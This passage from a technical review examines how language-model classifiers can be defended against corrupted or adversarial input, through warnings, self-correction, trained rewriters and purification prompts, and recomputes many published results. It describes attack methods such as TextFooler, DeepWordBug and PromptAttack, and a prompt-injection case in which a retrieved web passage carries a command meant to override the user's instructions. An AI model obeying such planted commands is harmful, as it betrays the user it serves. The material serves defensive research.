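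Most of the tasks are arithmetic, and none involves entailment, paraphrase or sentiment. StrategyQA, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, comes closest to classification. AQUA and CommonsenseQA are multiple choice, but the options change with every question.

On CommonsenseQA, jumbled letters lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 56.9%. The full method raised it to 71.3%, recovering 69% of the loss, while a dictionary-based spell-checker raised it to 61.6%. Irrelevant facts lowered accuracy only to 74.8%, and the method lowered it further, to 70.8%, so rewriting a text that needs little repair can do more harm than the corruption. Mu and colleagues report accuracy on clean questions only for the undefended model, so a reader can't work out what share of questions must be corrupted for the method to improve accuracy overall.

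For jumbled letters on AQUA, the method used 1,493 tokens per question, compared with 628 for the undefended model. Nearly half of the method's tokens went on writing the two instructions. This is done only once, but Mu and colleagues averaged it over just 254 questions. On a service with many thousands of questions, the average would approach 795 tokens per question, or about 27% more than with no defence.

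### When the answer survives elsewhere in the prompt

Prefixes have had their greatest success in a different setting. In *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025) gave models factual questions with ten passages from a web search and corrupted the last passage. Depending on the attack, that passage contained either a command meant to override the user's instructions or invented facts that supported a wrong answer.

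The ordinary prompt already had four worked examples. The defensive version numbers the passages and instructs the model to identify the relevant ones, and then the most reliable of these, meaning those that most of the others support. Its worked examples show this reasoning before the answer. The table gives GPT-4o's percentage accuracy on 100 items from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

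| | Ordinary prompt | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All passages intact | 60 | 63 |
| Planted command | 3 | 50 |
| Invented facts | 49 | 58 |

The rise from 3% to 50% therefore comes from resisting a planted command. Invented facts did much less damage, and the defence gained nine questions against them. Over 18 models and two question sets, the average gain was 25.2 points against commands and 12.2 against invented facts. Accuracy on clean text rose by 1.3 points on average but fell for some models. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, went from 72% to 66% on Natural Questions, though a difference of six questions in 100 could easily be chance.

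This defence works because nine passages are intact and the model can compare them to see where they agree. A short text for classification usually states each fact once. If a typo turns 48 deaths into 84, the model has no second copy to check. The defence might well succeed on a long article that gave the death toll three times. It would also fail on web passages if most of them repeated the invented fact.

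### What a warning can change

The noisy-channel formula for spelling correction helps to separate what a warning can supply from what it can't. Say a reader sees a word $x$ in a context $c$ and wonders whether the writer meant another word, $w$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of words in which the reader expects a slip, and $q$ the chance that a slip in $w$ produces exactly $x$. The odds that $x$ is a slip for $w$ are

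$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\times q\times\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(x\mid c)}$$

A warning raises $\varepsilon$ but gives no information about which errors are likely or which word suits the context. With a misspelling such as "meltde", $P(x\mid c)$ is practically zero, so the reader can detect the error without a warning. When the reader compares "melted" with another candidate, $\varepsilon$ is the same for both and cancels out. A warning can therefore help mainly with errors that produce real words, such as "weak" for "week", but in these cases it can also make the reader doubt correct text.

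A warning about errors can cast doubt on correct words. In the undamaged sentence "The country's unclear policy worries its neighbours", "unclear" could be mistaken for "nuclear" with its first two letters swapped. If "nuclear" is 20 times as likely as "unclear" in this context, and one in 40 slips in "nuclear" is this swap, then a reader who expects slips in 1% of words gives "unclear" a 0.5% chance of being a mistake. For a reader who expects them in 20% of words, the chance is 11%. The higher figure is justified if the text really has that many errors, but if the text is clean, the warning has raised the doubt for no reason, and an entailment judgement may be based on a word the writer never meant.

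Language models may not reason this way, and the evidence that warnings make them distrust sound text is indirect. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) compares two prompts for answering questions from a set of documents. Every model was less accurate with the prompt that specified what to return when the evidence was missing, probably because this instruction made the models give up too readily even when the right document was present. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' defensive prompt asked models to scrutinise every passage and left average accuracy on clean text about the same.

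Small losses on clean text matter more for a warning than for a stronger defence. If a warning raises accuracy by one point on corrupted inputs and lowers it by half a point on clean ones, overall accuracy improves only when more than a third of the inputs are corrupted.

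## Self-correction of a corrupted instruction

In self-correction, a language model, often the classifier itself, restores the corrupted text before classification begins, whereas a warning leaves the damaged words in the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues tested self-correction on corrupted instructions and compared it with several other defences.

### One repair for the whole dataset

A damaged instruction can lower accuracy on every item, but it needs only one repair. That repair takes at most five model calls, while repairing the about 5,500 items in this experiment's QNLI test set would take at least one call each. The operator can also read the repaired instruction, or try it on a few labelled items, before using it. But a false repair also affects every item.

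Self-correction is most useful where nobody proofreads the instruction, for example when someone hurriedly types one into a tool that applies it to every row of a spreadsheet. It offers little protection against an intruder, who could replace the instruction as easily as damage it.

### The experiment

Agrawal and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large, a much smaller model that Google made by instruction-tuning T5. The datasets were QNLI, SST-2 and CoLA. In CoLA, the model decides whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Each dataset had six instructions, three that stated the task directly and three that gave the model a role, such as "As a sentiment classifier".

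DeepWordBug damaged the instructions by editing characters, and TextFooler by substituting words. Both searched greedily for the most harmful edits, leaving class labels and common words like "the" unchanged. The search continued until it ran out of options or queries, rather than stopping once accuracy had fallen by a set amount, so the losses are probably larger than ordinary typos would cause.

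The attacker doesn't seem to have adapted to the defences, since the formula for the performance drop uses the same damaged instruction for every defence. An attacker who could search against the repaired instruction might do more harm.

### The repair prompt

In the prompt, the defender tells the model that an attacker may have altered a sentence and asks for only the original. The prompt also lists words that the model must not change, which protects the class labels. Without that list, the model might change "positive" to "favourable", and a program that checks for "positive" would miss the answer.

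Three worked examples follow, all instructions for MNLI. In one, "Determine if the given pair of sentences displays entailment" has become "Specifies if the made coupling of condemns exposure entailment". TextFooler apparently replaced "sentences" with "condemns", which is related to its legal meaning.

In the basic version, the model repairs the instruction once. In the iterative version, it repairs its own output again with the same prompt until the text stops changing, for at most five rounds. The model always chooses the most probable next token, so another round on unchanged text would give the same result. The five-round limit ends any loop in which the model alternates between two wordings.

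Another version fine-tunes the model on 2,882 pairs of damaged and clean text. Most pairs come from *Adversarial GLUE*, and none come from the three test datasets. But the pairs include output from TextFooler and DeepWordBug, so the training covered the kinds of damage used in the test.

### Results

The table gives the performance drop rate, so 0.077 means the model lost 7.7% of its clean accuracy. Each figure is an average over both models, all three datasets and all six instructions. The last column shows how much each method reduced the average drop.

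| Method | Weights needed | Character edits | Word substitutions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 0.077 | 0.174 | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | none | 0.110 | 0.182 | −16.3% |
| Voting over five repairs | none | 0.037 | 0.130 | 33.3% |
| Representation alignment | the classifier's | 0.053 | 0.113 | 33.8% |
| Self-correction, one round | none | 0.016 | 0.130 | 41.7% |
| Self-correction, iterative | none | 0.015 | 0.125 | 44.3% |
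| Fine-tuned self-correction, iterative | the repairing model's | 0.030 | 0.072 | 59.2% |

Representation alignment is the method that adds weights to the classifier. Fine-tuned self-correction still counts as a black-box defence if a separate model repairs the instruction.

One round of self-correction removed 41.7% of the loss overall, but it removed 79% of the loss from character edits and only 25% of the loss from word substitutions. More rounds helped little in either case.

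Llama 3, the larger model, lost 19.2% of its clean accuracy, while Flan-T5 lost 5.9%. Iterative self-correction cut these losses to 11.9% and 2.1%. It removed about half of the loss on CoLA and SST-2 but only 35% on QNLI, where it did slightly worse than a single round of self-correction.

Both models are old, but newer ones also lose accuracy when prompts are damaged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested several kinds of word-level damage, such as typos and split words, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful kind on each benchmark lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Most of this damage was in the questions, so the figures don't show how much these models would gain from a repaired instruction.

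### Why substituted words are harder to restore

A character edit usually leaves most of the word in place. "Evaluane" is not an English word, and "Evaluate" is the obvious correction. The word substitution in "Estimating the emotion of the given text" produces a slightly awkward phrase, but every word is spelled correctly and the request makes sense, so the model is unlikely to change it. The substitution can still lower accuracy, because the search selected the words for their effect on this particular classifier.

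Other substitutions remove the information needed to recover the instruction. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) gives an example in which TextFooler changed "decide if its grammar is" to "decide if ses typist is". The labels "Acceptable" and "Unacceptable" remain, but they could apply to almost anything. A human reader would probably not guess that the task is about grammar either, so this edit falls outside the definition of text corruption.

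Self-correction worked much better on typos than on word substitutions, even though all three examples in the repair prompt show word substitutions. A lack of suitable examples therefore can't explain the difference. Extra rounds of self-correction don't solve the problem, because a plausible but wrong repair looks even less like an error in the next round.

Fine-tuning helped most with substituted words, where it removed 59% of the loss. TextFooler draws its replacements from one set of word vectors, so a model can learn to reverse some of its recurring substitutions, such as "condemns" for "sentences". This advantage might shrink against an attacker with a different source of synonyms. The fine-tuned version did worse on character edits than the model without extra training.

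Agrawal and colleagues also used a separate embedding model to compare the vectors of clean and damaged instructions. TextFooler moved the vectors further than DeepWordBug did, and larger shifts generally went with larger drops in performance. The correlation between similarity and performance drop was −0.70 for character edits and −0.55 for word substitutions. They interpret the shift as a change in meaning. For typos, the shift may also occur because the embedding model handles the same misspelled words poorly as the classifier does.

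### Why more predictable text made matters worse

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, the quantity that Zhu and colleagues used to detect damaged words. Damage usually raises perplexity, so a defender might hope to undo the damage by searching for a wording with lower perplexity.

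Agrawal and colleagues' version ranks the instruction's words by how much deleting each one changes the perplexity, leaving out labels and common function words. It masks the top-ranked word, and DistilRoBERTa, a small relative of BERT, produces five replacements. The language model GPT-2 then scores the resulting instructions. The method keeps the five with the lowest perplexity and repeats the process on them with the next word in the ranking, for up to ten words.

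A limit of ten words lets the method replace every word it may change in a short instruction. "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative'" has only about five such words. If the method masks "sentiment", "quality" might fit the gap just as well and give a lower perplexity, but it would change the task. This can happen because perplexity measures how ordinary the English is, regardless of whether the sentence still describes the right task.

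On clean instructions, the method lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. The neighbouring words were intact, so DistilRoBERTa probably predicted the original word or a close synonym. In a corrupted instruction, some of the neighbouring words are wrong too, so each replacement can take the text further from the original.

The method increased the loss from character edits by 43% and the loss from word substitutions by 5%. A likely reason for the difference is that masking a typo also discards its correct letters. DISP had the same weakness.

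### Voting over five repairs

For the voting method, the model repaired the instruction five times with the same prompt. It ran at a temperature of one, so it sampled words according to their probability instead of always taking the most likely one. The classifier then labelled every item once with each of the five repaired instructions, and the majority label was used. On QNLI, this takes about 27,500 classifications instead of 5,500.

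Sampling helps little when the best repair is obvious. For "Evaluane", the model's first choice is almost certainly right, and random sampling sometimes replaces it with a worse one. This is a likely reason voting removed only 52% of the loss from character edits, while a single repair removed 79%.

Substituted words allow more plausible repairs, which gives sampling a better chance of finding a useful one. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that voting and representation alignment suit damage that changes the meaning more. On word substitutions, alignment beat self-correction without fine-tuning, but voting over five repairs only matched a single repair and took five times as much computation for classification. All five repairs came from the same misleading words, so they probably shared many errors.

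### Clean instructions

Self-correction lowered accuracy on clean instructions by 0.1 points without training and by 1.0 points with fine-tuning. Voting lowered it by 0.1 points, and representation alignment lowered it by 0.3.

A one-point loss is small compared with a clean accuracy of about 80%, but it is roughly a tenth of what the damage itself removed. Multiplying average clean accuracy by one minus the average drop gives a rough accuracy on damaged instructions of 70.0% with no defence, 74.4% with iterative self-correction and 75.1% with the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning therefore raises accuracy by about 0.7 points on damaged instructions and lowers it by 0.9 on clean ones. It improves on iterative self-correction only if more than half of all instructions are damaged, or if the damage consists mainly of substituted words.

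By the same estimate, iterative self-correction without fine-tuning breaks even when about 2% of instructions are damaged.

### Longer instructions

Iterative self-correction has been much less successful on programming tasks, where each problem has its own instruction, so the model has to make a new repair every time. *CREME* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on damaged prompts that had lowered a model's success rate by at least 30 points. Self-correction made the results worse in six of eight settings.

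The effect of self-correction depended heavily on the problem set. When prompts had missing letters and neighbouring-key typos, self-correction raised the share of MBPP problems that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved from 19.0% to 44.4%, but lowered the share of HumanEval problems it solved from 30.0% to 1.4%. Liu and colleagues point out that HumanEval prompts average 232 characters, against 88 for MBPP, which gives the repair more opportunity to change the original meaning. They attribute the poor results of CodeLlama, the other model they tested, to its lack of instruction tuning.

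Drift alone may not explain a fall to 1.4%. HumanEval prompts include the first line of the required function and examples of its output. If the model returned only a tidied description, the programs it then wrote could fail the tests because they lacked the right function name.

In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later tested iterative self-correction on 27 combinations of model, problem set and type of damage. It improved results in 15, worsened them in nine and left three unchanged, with an average change of almost exactly zero. It gained 1.1 points on character edits but lost 0.2 on word edits and 0.8 on rewritten paragraphs. Agrawal and colleagues also found typos easier to repair than word-level damage.

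For their own training method, they added a simple check that users of self-correction could copy. If $p$ is the damaged prompt and $p'$ the repaired one, they keep the damaged prompt whenever

$$\frac{|\text{len}(p)-\text{len}(p')|}{\max(\text{len}(p),1)}>0.5$$

The check catches a repair that deletes half the prompt or adds a long invented requirement, but it can't catch a single wrong word, which may matter more in a short classification instruction.

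### Training on damaged instructions

A defender with access to the weights can instead train the model to follow damaged instructions. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained four models on about 123,000 instructions and varied the share they damaged, using six types of edit that included misspellings, deleted words and substituted words.

Training on damaged instructions helped only slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Llama 3.1 70B scored 72.8% with damaged instructions after training only on damaged ones, compared with 71.4% after training only on clean ones. The other three models gained half a point or less. The training also didn't solve the problem of missing information. When "correct adjective order" was changed to "following adjective order" in a question, the Llama model chose the wrong answer.

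*Towards Self-Robust LLMs* reports larger gains from training on pairs of clean and damaged prompts. The training brings the model's output for a damaged prompt closer to its output for the clean version and further from its output for an unrelated prompt. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MNLI, MRPC, QNLI, QQP and SST-2.

| Training | Clean | Character edits | Word substitutions |
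|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 72.1 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on damaged prompts | 77.9 | 78.0 | 75.0 |
| Training on pairs | 83.9 | 83.9 | 82.3 |

Training on pairs reduced the accuracy lost to word substitutions from 6.8 points to 1.6. But the training data contained the same types of damage as the test data, and similar tasks. Accuracy on clean prompts also rose by 8.6 points, which means that much of the improvement came from practice at the tasks. The experiment didn't include self-correction, so it can't show whether self-correction works better than training on pairs.

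Training may help less on unfamiliar tasks. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks, varying the wording of the instructions but adding no typos. After every kind of training tried, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40 to 57% of performance. CoIN, an earlier method that also compares matching and unrelated prompts, often did no better than using one wording per training batch.

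## Self-correction of the text to be classified

Unlike an instruction, each text to be classified needs its own repair. The repairing model also has fewer clues to work from, because a review or a question can be about almost anything, while an instruction follows a familiar pattern and contains the label words.

### Trained rewriters

Before instruction-tuned models could correct corrupted text from a prompt, researchers trained a separate model to do it. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) introduced ATINTER, a rewriter built from a T5 model with 220 million parameters. The researchers ran TextFooler on a training set and kept every intermediate version of each attacked text. If the attack replaced four words one after another, ATINTER learned to recover the original from the text after each replacement. It also learned to return clean texts unchanged, which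 is probably why it reduced accuracy on them so little.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on clean text and, under attack, 100 minus the attack success rate.

| Dataset | Clean, no defence | Clean, ATINTER | TextFooler, no defence | TextFooler, ATINTER | DeepWordBug, no defence | DeepWordBug, ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 4.8 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 25.3 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 83.0 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 9.5 |
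| AG News | 94.9 | 94.7 | 18.2 | 73.0 | 38.9 | 49.7 |

Classification of news topics again held up best under attack. The gains against DeepWordBug were smaller, as one would expect given that the rewriter had been exposed only to word substitutions. This was a hard test because the attacker could search against the rewriter and classifier together, with no limit on queries.

Gupta and colleagues also put the rewriter trained on SST-2 in front of classifiers for other datasets. It still helped on news, raising the TextFooler figure from 18.2 to 30.8. In one headline it changed "bushmeat barter" back to "bushmeat trade", although it had been trained on film reviews. On MNLI, the figure rose only from 1.1 to 2.8. Increasing the rewriter from 60 million to three billion parameters raised the average figure over five attacks on SST-2 from 21.9 to 45.9, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. This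 gave some reason to hope that a much larger general-purpose model could correct the text without training.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) traces purification back to Li and colleagues' masking and refilling, which it describes as a single step of corruption and restoration. Later systems such as DiffuseDef repeat that step many times on the classifier's internal vectors, so they are no longer black-box defences.

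### The LLAMOS prompt

LLAMOS ("Large Language Model Sentinel"), by Lin and colleagues, uses a prompt instead of training to make a language model rewrite the text. GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 then classifies the rewritten text.

The prompt first describes the input, for example as a premise and a hypothesis, and names the classification task. It then includes a warning that some texts may have been attacked and an instruction to write a new sentence with the same meaning, leaving clean text as it is and changing attacked text "so that it is classified as the correct label".

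There are six rules for the rewriting:

1. Change as few characters as possible.
2. Correct clear spelling errors.
3. Remove redundant symbols.
4. Replace, delete, add or reorder words if necessary.
5. Improve the structure to make the text easier to read.
6. Make the sentence coherent and logical.

The last two rules conflict with the first. If a clumsy sentence has one typo, rule 1 requires correcting a single letter, while rule 5 requires writing a new sentence. Many genuine reviews are neither coherent nor logical.

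When the rewriter misses an attack, the defender can send a second message with a hint about what to look for. In one case an attacker had added a sad face, ":(", to "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie". The rewriter left it in and the classifier labelled the review negative, but with the hint the rewriter removed it and the label was correct again. On SST-2 reviews with extra characters at the end, the hint raised accuracy from 89.06% to 97.66%, and from 66.41% to 92.19% when the attacking model was given worked examples. Lin and colleagues call this in-context learning, although the hint is an instruction with no examples.

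All four figures are exact multiples of 1/128, so the samples probably had 128 reviews each, which would make the two gains 11 and 33 more correct answers. The second gain is far too large to be chance. But the defender has to know the attack before writing the hint, and the same hint would also remove a sad face written by the reviewer, which is evidence of the review's sentiment.

### The reported results

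The attacks come from *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023), which introduced PromptAttack, a program that prompts a language model to rewrite a text to change its label but not its meaning. It has nine methods, three each for characters, words and whole sentences. The main form tries all nine and succeeds if any fools the classifier. A filter rejects versions that alter too many words or differ too much from the original on an automatic similarity score. A second form also gives the attacking model worked examples.

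The table gives attack success rates against GPT-3.5 as percentages. MNLI has two test sets, one from the same sources as its training data and one from other sources.

| Task | No examples, undefended | No examples, LLAMOS | Examples, undefended | Examples, LLAMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.00 | 23.77 | 75.23 | 48.94 |
| RTE | 34.30 | 8.91 | 36.12 | 9.58 |
| QQP | 37.03 | 16.11 | 39.61 | 16.49 |
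| QNLI | 40.39 | 11.69 | 49.00 | 14.33 |
| MNLI, same sources | 44.00 | 17.66 | 45.97 | 19.05 |
| MNLI, other sources | 43.51 | 5.65 | 44.10 | 7.73 |

Calculated from the corresponding accuracy figures, recovery for the attack without examples is about 72% on SST-2, 88% on RTE, 72% on QQP and 83% on QNLI. These would be among the best results for any black-box defence.

For Llama 2 on SST-2, Lin and colleagues break accuracy down by type of attack:

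| Attack | Clean | Undefended | Characters, purified | Words, purified | Sentences, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 92.18 | 47.93 | 83.59 | 85.03 | 84.62 |
| With examples | 92.18 | 30.42 | 85.16 | 79.13 | 68.96 |

Giving the attacker worked examples made no difference to the character attacks but made the sentence attacks much harder to undo. A good paraphrase leaves no misspelling or stray symbol for the rewriter to find. The same happened with GPT-3.5. With the rewriter in place, its reported accuracy on paraphrased SST-2 reviews was 85.83% when the attacker had no examples and 58.77% when it had them. On reviews with altered sentence structure, the examples lowered accuracy from 79.31% to 49.86%, which is no better than chance.

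The last figure in the Llama 2 table is 68.96, but the text of the paper gives it as 86.96, with two digits swapped. The table is more likely to be right, because the attack success rate against the defended Llama 2 was also higher with examples (37.82%) than without them (21.18%).

The two undefended accuracies in the table appear to be swapped. Lin and colleagues report attack success rates against undefended Llama 2 of 66.77% without examples and 48.39% with them. Reducing a clean accuracy of 92.18% by those proportions gives about 30.6% and 47.6%, the reverse of the order in the table. *An LLM can Fool Itself* explains that examples weaken the attack here because Llama 2 tends to copy their format into its output, which the filter then rejects.

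For GPT-3.5, the six LLAMOS rates without examples average 13.97%, not the printed 13.22%.

### Nine attacks against one

A more serious problem is that the recovery figures compare two different attacks. The undefended accuracy is for all nine variants together, where the attack succeeds if any one of them fools the model. The purified accuracy is an average over the nine variants tested separately, and a single variant seldom fools GPT-3.5 even without a defence.

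We can estimate the size of this effect from the undefended rates in *An LLM can Fool Itself*. The fourth column below shows the "recovery" produced by switching from nine variants to one without any defence.

| Task | Success of nine variants together | Average success of one variant | Recovery from the switch alone | Recovery with LLAMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.0% | 11.6% | 79% | 72% |
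| RTE | 34.3% | 7.7% | 78% | 88% |
| QQP | 37.0% | 8.5% | 77% | 72% |
| QNLI | 40.4% | 8.2% | 80% | 83% |

Leaving every text unchanged would have worked about as well. The last two columns aren't exactly comparable, since one reports attack success and the other accuracy, but the gap between them indicates that rewriting helped little, if at all.

The purified accuracies for individual attacks on GPT-3.5 are also odd. On QQP, each of the five below equals 93/128 (about 72.66%) times the share of attacks that failed against the *undefended* model.

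| Attack on QQP | Undefended attack success | 93/128 × share of failed attacks | Reported purified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 6.60 | 67.86 | 67.86 |
| Neutral words added | 4.25 | 69.57 | 69.57 |
| Random handle added | 12.10 | 63.86 | 63.86 |
| Paraphrase | 10.98 | 64.68 | 64.68 |
| Altered structure | 12.50 | 63.57 | 63.57 |

The five figures for attacks with examples match in the same way, and those for RTE and MNLI follow the pattern with different multipliers. Independent measurements would not agree to the second decimal place. Lin and colleagues most likely measured one accuracy on 128 question pairs and multiplied it by failure rates from the earlier paper. If so, the figures can't show which attacks the rewriter undoes.

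The attack success rates are a better guide, but the undefended rates are identical to those in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, which used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues defended a later version, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model. Rewriting also cut attack success to 5.65% on one half of MNLI but only to 17.66% on the other, which is hard to explain when the task is the same and the undefended rates were nearly equal.

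The hint experiment is more convincing than any of this, because there the comparison is between two prompts and not between two attacks.

### A rewriter against an attacker

Lin and colleagues also set two language models against each other. One altered reviews to mislead the classifier, the other repaired them, and the first then attacked the repaired text. Neither model prevailed over five rounds, with accuracy between 83.6% and 96.1% after each repair and between 28.1% and 56.3% after each new attack. After a few rounds, the exchange sometimes looped, with both models repeating sentences they had used before.

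The higher figures are more relevant to a deployed system, where the rewriter always acts after the attacker. But this attacker targeted the classifier without the rewriter. A better attacker would look for texts that still mislead the classifier after rewriting, as the attacks on ATINTER did. The contest doesn't measure how often it would find them.

### Repairing the text or choosing the label

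The LLAMOS prompt specifies the task and includes an instruction to produce text that will receive the correct label. A capable model could follow this instruction by predicting the label first and then writing a sentence to fit it, in which case the classifier would only reproduce that model's prediction.

Suppose a task has two labels. The rewriter picks the right one with probability $a$ and writes a text that fits its choice, and the classifier reads the intended label from that text with probability $b$. The accuracy of the whole system is then

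$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

With $a=0.95$ and $b=0.97$, this comes to 92.3%, about the same as Llama 2's accuracy on clean SST-2 reviews, even though the system restores no damaged words. Such a system can even exceed the classifier's accuracy on clean text. The hinted score of 97.66% is 5.5 points above Llama 2's clean accuracy. If Llama 2 was the classifier in that test, simple cleaning can't easily explain the difference.

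Lin and colleagues discuss one failure that shows how the score can favour the wrong behaviour. An attacker had inserted "not" into "it's a charming and often affecting journey" and added a random handle. The rewriter removed the handle but kept "not", and the classifier labelled the result negative. This counted as a failed defence because the original label was positive. But the altered sentence is negative, so both models handled it correctly, whereas deleting "not" would have counted as a success.

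In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) put the correct label in the prompt. They told GPT-3.5 to act as a teacher marking a quiz, gave it the attacked text with the classifier's wrong answer and the right one, and asked it to write a sentence with the same meaning that the classifier would label correctly. No real defender could use this prompt, because it requires the label that the classifier is supposed to predict.

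They tested it on AG News with a fine-tuned BERT as the classifier and a TextFooler attack that had 50 substitutes for each word. They also tried two reduced prompts.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 95.12 |
| Attack, no defence | 19.4 |
| Full prompt, with the correct label | 81.3 |
| Without the instruction to match the correct label | 78.0 |
| Request for a paraphrase only | 52.7 |

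Removing the instruction lowered performance by only 3.3 points, and Moraffah and colleagues conclude that the method would work nearly as well if the correct label were unknown. That follows only if the label was also removed from the prompt, but they mention removing only the instruction. Even a prompt that gave only the wrong answer would help, by ruling out one of the four topics.

The paraphrase prompt, which contains no labels, recovered roughly 44% of the lost accuracy, compared with 82% for the full prompt. These percentages are rough because the undefended figure comes from Li and colleagues, whose own BERT scored 92.0% on clean text. The paraphrase prompt also does not mention an attack, so the 25-point gap between it and the second prompt could come from the labels, the warning or both. A prompt with the warning but no labels would have separated the two effects.

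GPT-3.5 was given the answer in the full prompt and still failed on almost one text in five. It seems to have stayed close to the attacked wording, as the prompt required, even when this left the classifier with misleading words. This is one reason not to dismiss the whole method as disguised classification.

Even so, it often restored the text poorly. One news item was about an email scam that had targeted the head of a police fraud squad. TextFooler changed "fraud squad chief" to "deception battalion massa", and the "purified" text kept that phrase. BERT still assigned the right topic, science, with a probability of 99.4%, presumably because the rewritten sentence was clearly about phishing.

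### Restoring words without knowing the task

A model that has to restore single words and isn't told what they are for can't guess a label. Moffett and Dhingra (2025), in *Close or Cloze?*, tested language models and people this way. They damaged common English words using nine methods in three groups. Phonetic changes keep the sound of the word, typing changes add, drop or rearrange letters, and visual changes use characters that look like the originals. Five people each restored 500 words without surrounding text.

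The table gives the percentage of words restored. The models had no worked examples.

| | Phonetic | Typing | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.3 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 74.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.9 | 59.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.7 | 47.8 | 32.3 |
| GNU Aspell, a spell-checker | 65.8 | 47.2 | 37.9 |

GPT-3.5 restored damaged words about as well as people did, and GPT-4 did better on everything except phonetic changes. The human scores are not an upper limit, since the participants made typing mistakes and worked through hundreds of words in a row. All these models are old by now. Still, a model of GPT-3.5's class can evidently restore many damaged words without a label, so some of what LLAMOS does may well be real repair of the text.

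Llama 2 7B was worse than the spell-checker on phonetic and visual changes. It is therefore doubtful that a small open model should be used as the rewriter just because it is already the classifier.

Context helps models restore damaged words, though less than one might expect. Moffett and Dhingra damaged one word in each of 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers and asked smaller models to restore it, first alone and then within the otherwise intact abstract. For typing changes, Llama 2 13B restored 53% of the words alone and about 73% in context. Context let it restore half of the words it had missed, but it also got 7% of the words it had restored alone wrong, presumably because the context suggested something else.

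They then tested whether repairing the altered words is enough to restore a classifier's performance. Mistral 7B judged whether social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen offending comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Visually altering half of the eligible words lowered AUC from 0.80 to 0.65. ByT5, a small model that reads bytes instead of tokens, then repaired every word that contained a character outside the basic English set. This raised AUC to 0.77, recovering 80% of the loss.

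ByT5 had no knowledge of offensive language, so this recovery must come from the words. Fine-tuning on the same kinds of visual change gave it a large advantage. It restored 79% of visually altered words after training on visual changes, but just 22% after training only on phonetic and typing changes. The rule for selecting words also suits visual damage better than ordinary typos, since a typo like "meltde" contains only basic English letters and would never reach the repairer.

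### A written explanation

*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) has the rewriter explain its changes. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before answering, checks the text for damaged characters, odd words, suspicious structure and shifts in meaning. It then decides whether the text has been attacked and returns a cleaned version with a short explanation. GPT-3.5 then classifies the text.

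The table gives attack success rates for PromptAttack in per cent. Guan and colleagues used only a sample of QQP.

| Task | No examples, undefended | No examples, defended | Examples, undefended | Examples, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.00 | 40.89 | 75.23 | 48.61 |
| RTE | 34.30 | 13.18 | 36.12 | 10.32 |
| QQP | 21.50 | 18.57 | 17.26 | 14.01 |
| IMDB | 38.71 | 30.11 | – | – |

The undefended figures for SST-2 and RTE again match those in *An LLM can Fool Itself* to the second decimal. On QQP and IMDB, where Guan and colleagues apparently ran the undefended model themselves, the defence removed 14% to 22% of successful attacks. On SST-2 and RTE, it seems to have removed 27% to 71%. The smaller benefit is more believable, though IMDB reviews are also harder to repair because they are long.

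A user who can afford to run DeepSeek-Reasoner on every text could ask it for the label instead. The only baseline in the experiment is GPT-3.5 without a defence, so the results don't show whether rewriting the text works better than classifying it directly with DeepSeek-Reasoner.

The explanations are persuasive but not always correct. One QQP question asked about a "short term and long term gaol for 2017". DeepSeek-Reasoner correctly changed this to "goal", a correction that a rule based on frequency alone can easily miss. But its explanation was that "gaol" sounds like "goal" (it sounds like "jail") and that somebody had probably misspelled it on purpose to get past a keyword filter. It gave a similar motive for "gurl" in a news sentence about a child.

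Two people rated the explanations for 40 successful defences. They found these explanations clearer than those from a version of the prompt without step-by-step reasoning, and the share of cases in which at least one rater would trust the system rose from 42.5% to 72.5%. Nobody rated explanations of failed defences. A fluent explanation of a false repair might convince a person who would otherwise have noticed the mistake.

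### What a rewrite can do to each task

In sentiment tasks, the danger is that the rewriter makes a mixed review consistent. One IMDB reviewer in the *ExplainableGuard* experiment called a film sad and touching but complained about the ending. The attacked version of the review finished with "except for that, I hate the movie". DeepSeek-Reasoner replaced "hate" with "love" because the rest of the review was favourable. The repair was probably correct, but it reversed the review's most explicit statement of opinion on the basis of the model's own estimate of the sentiment.

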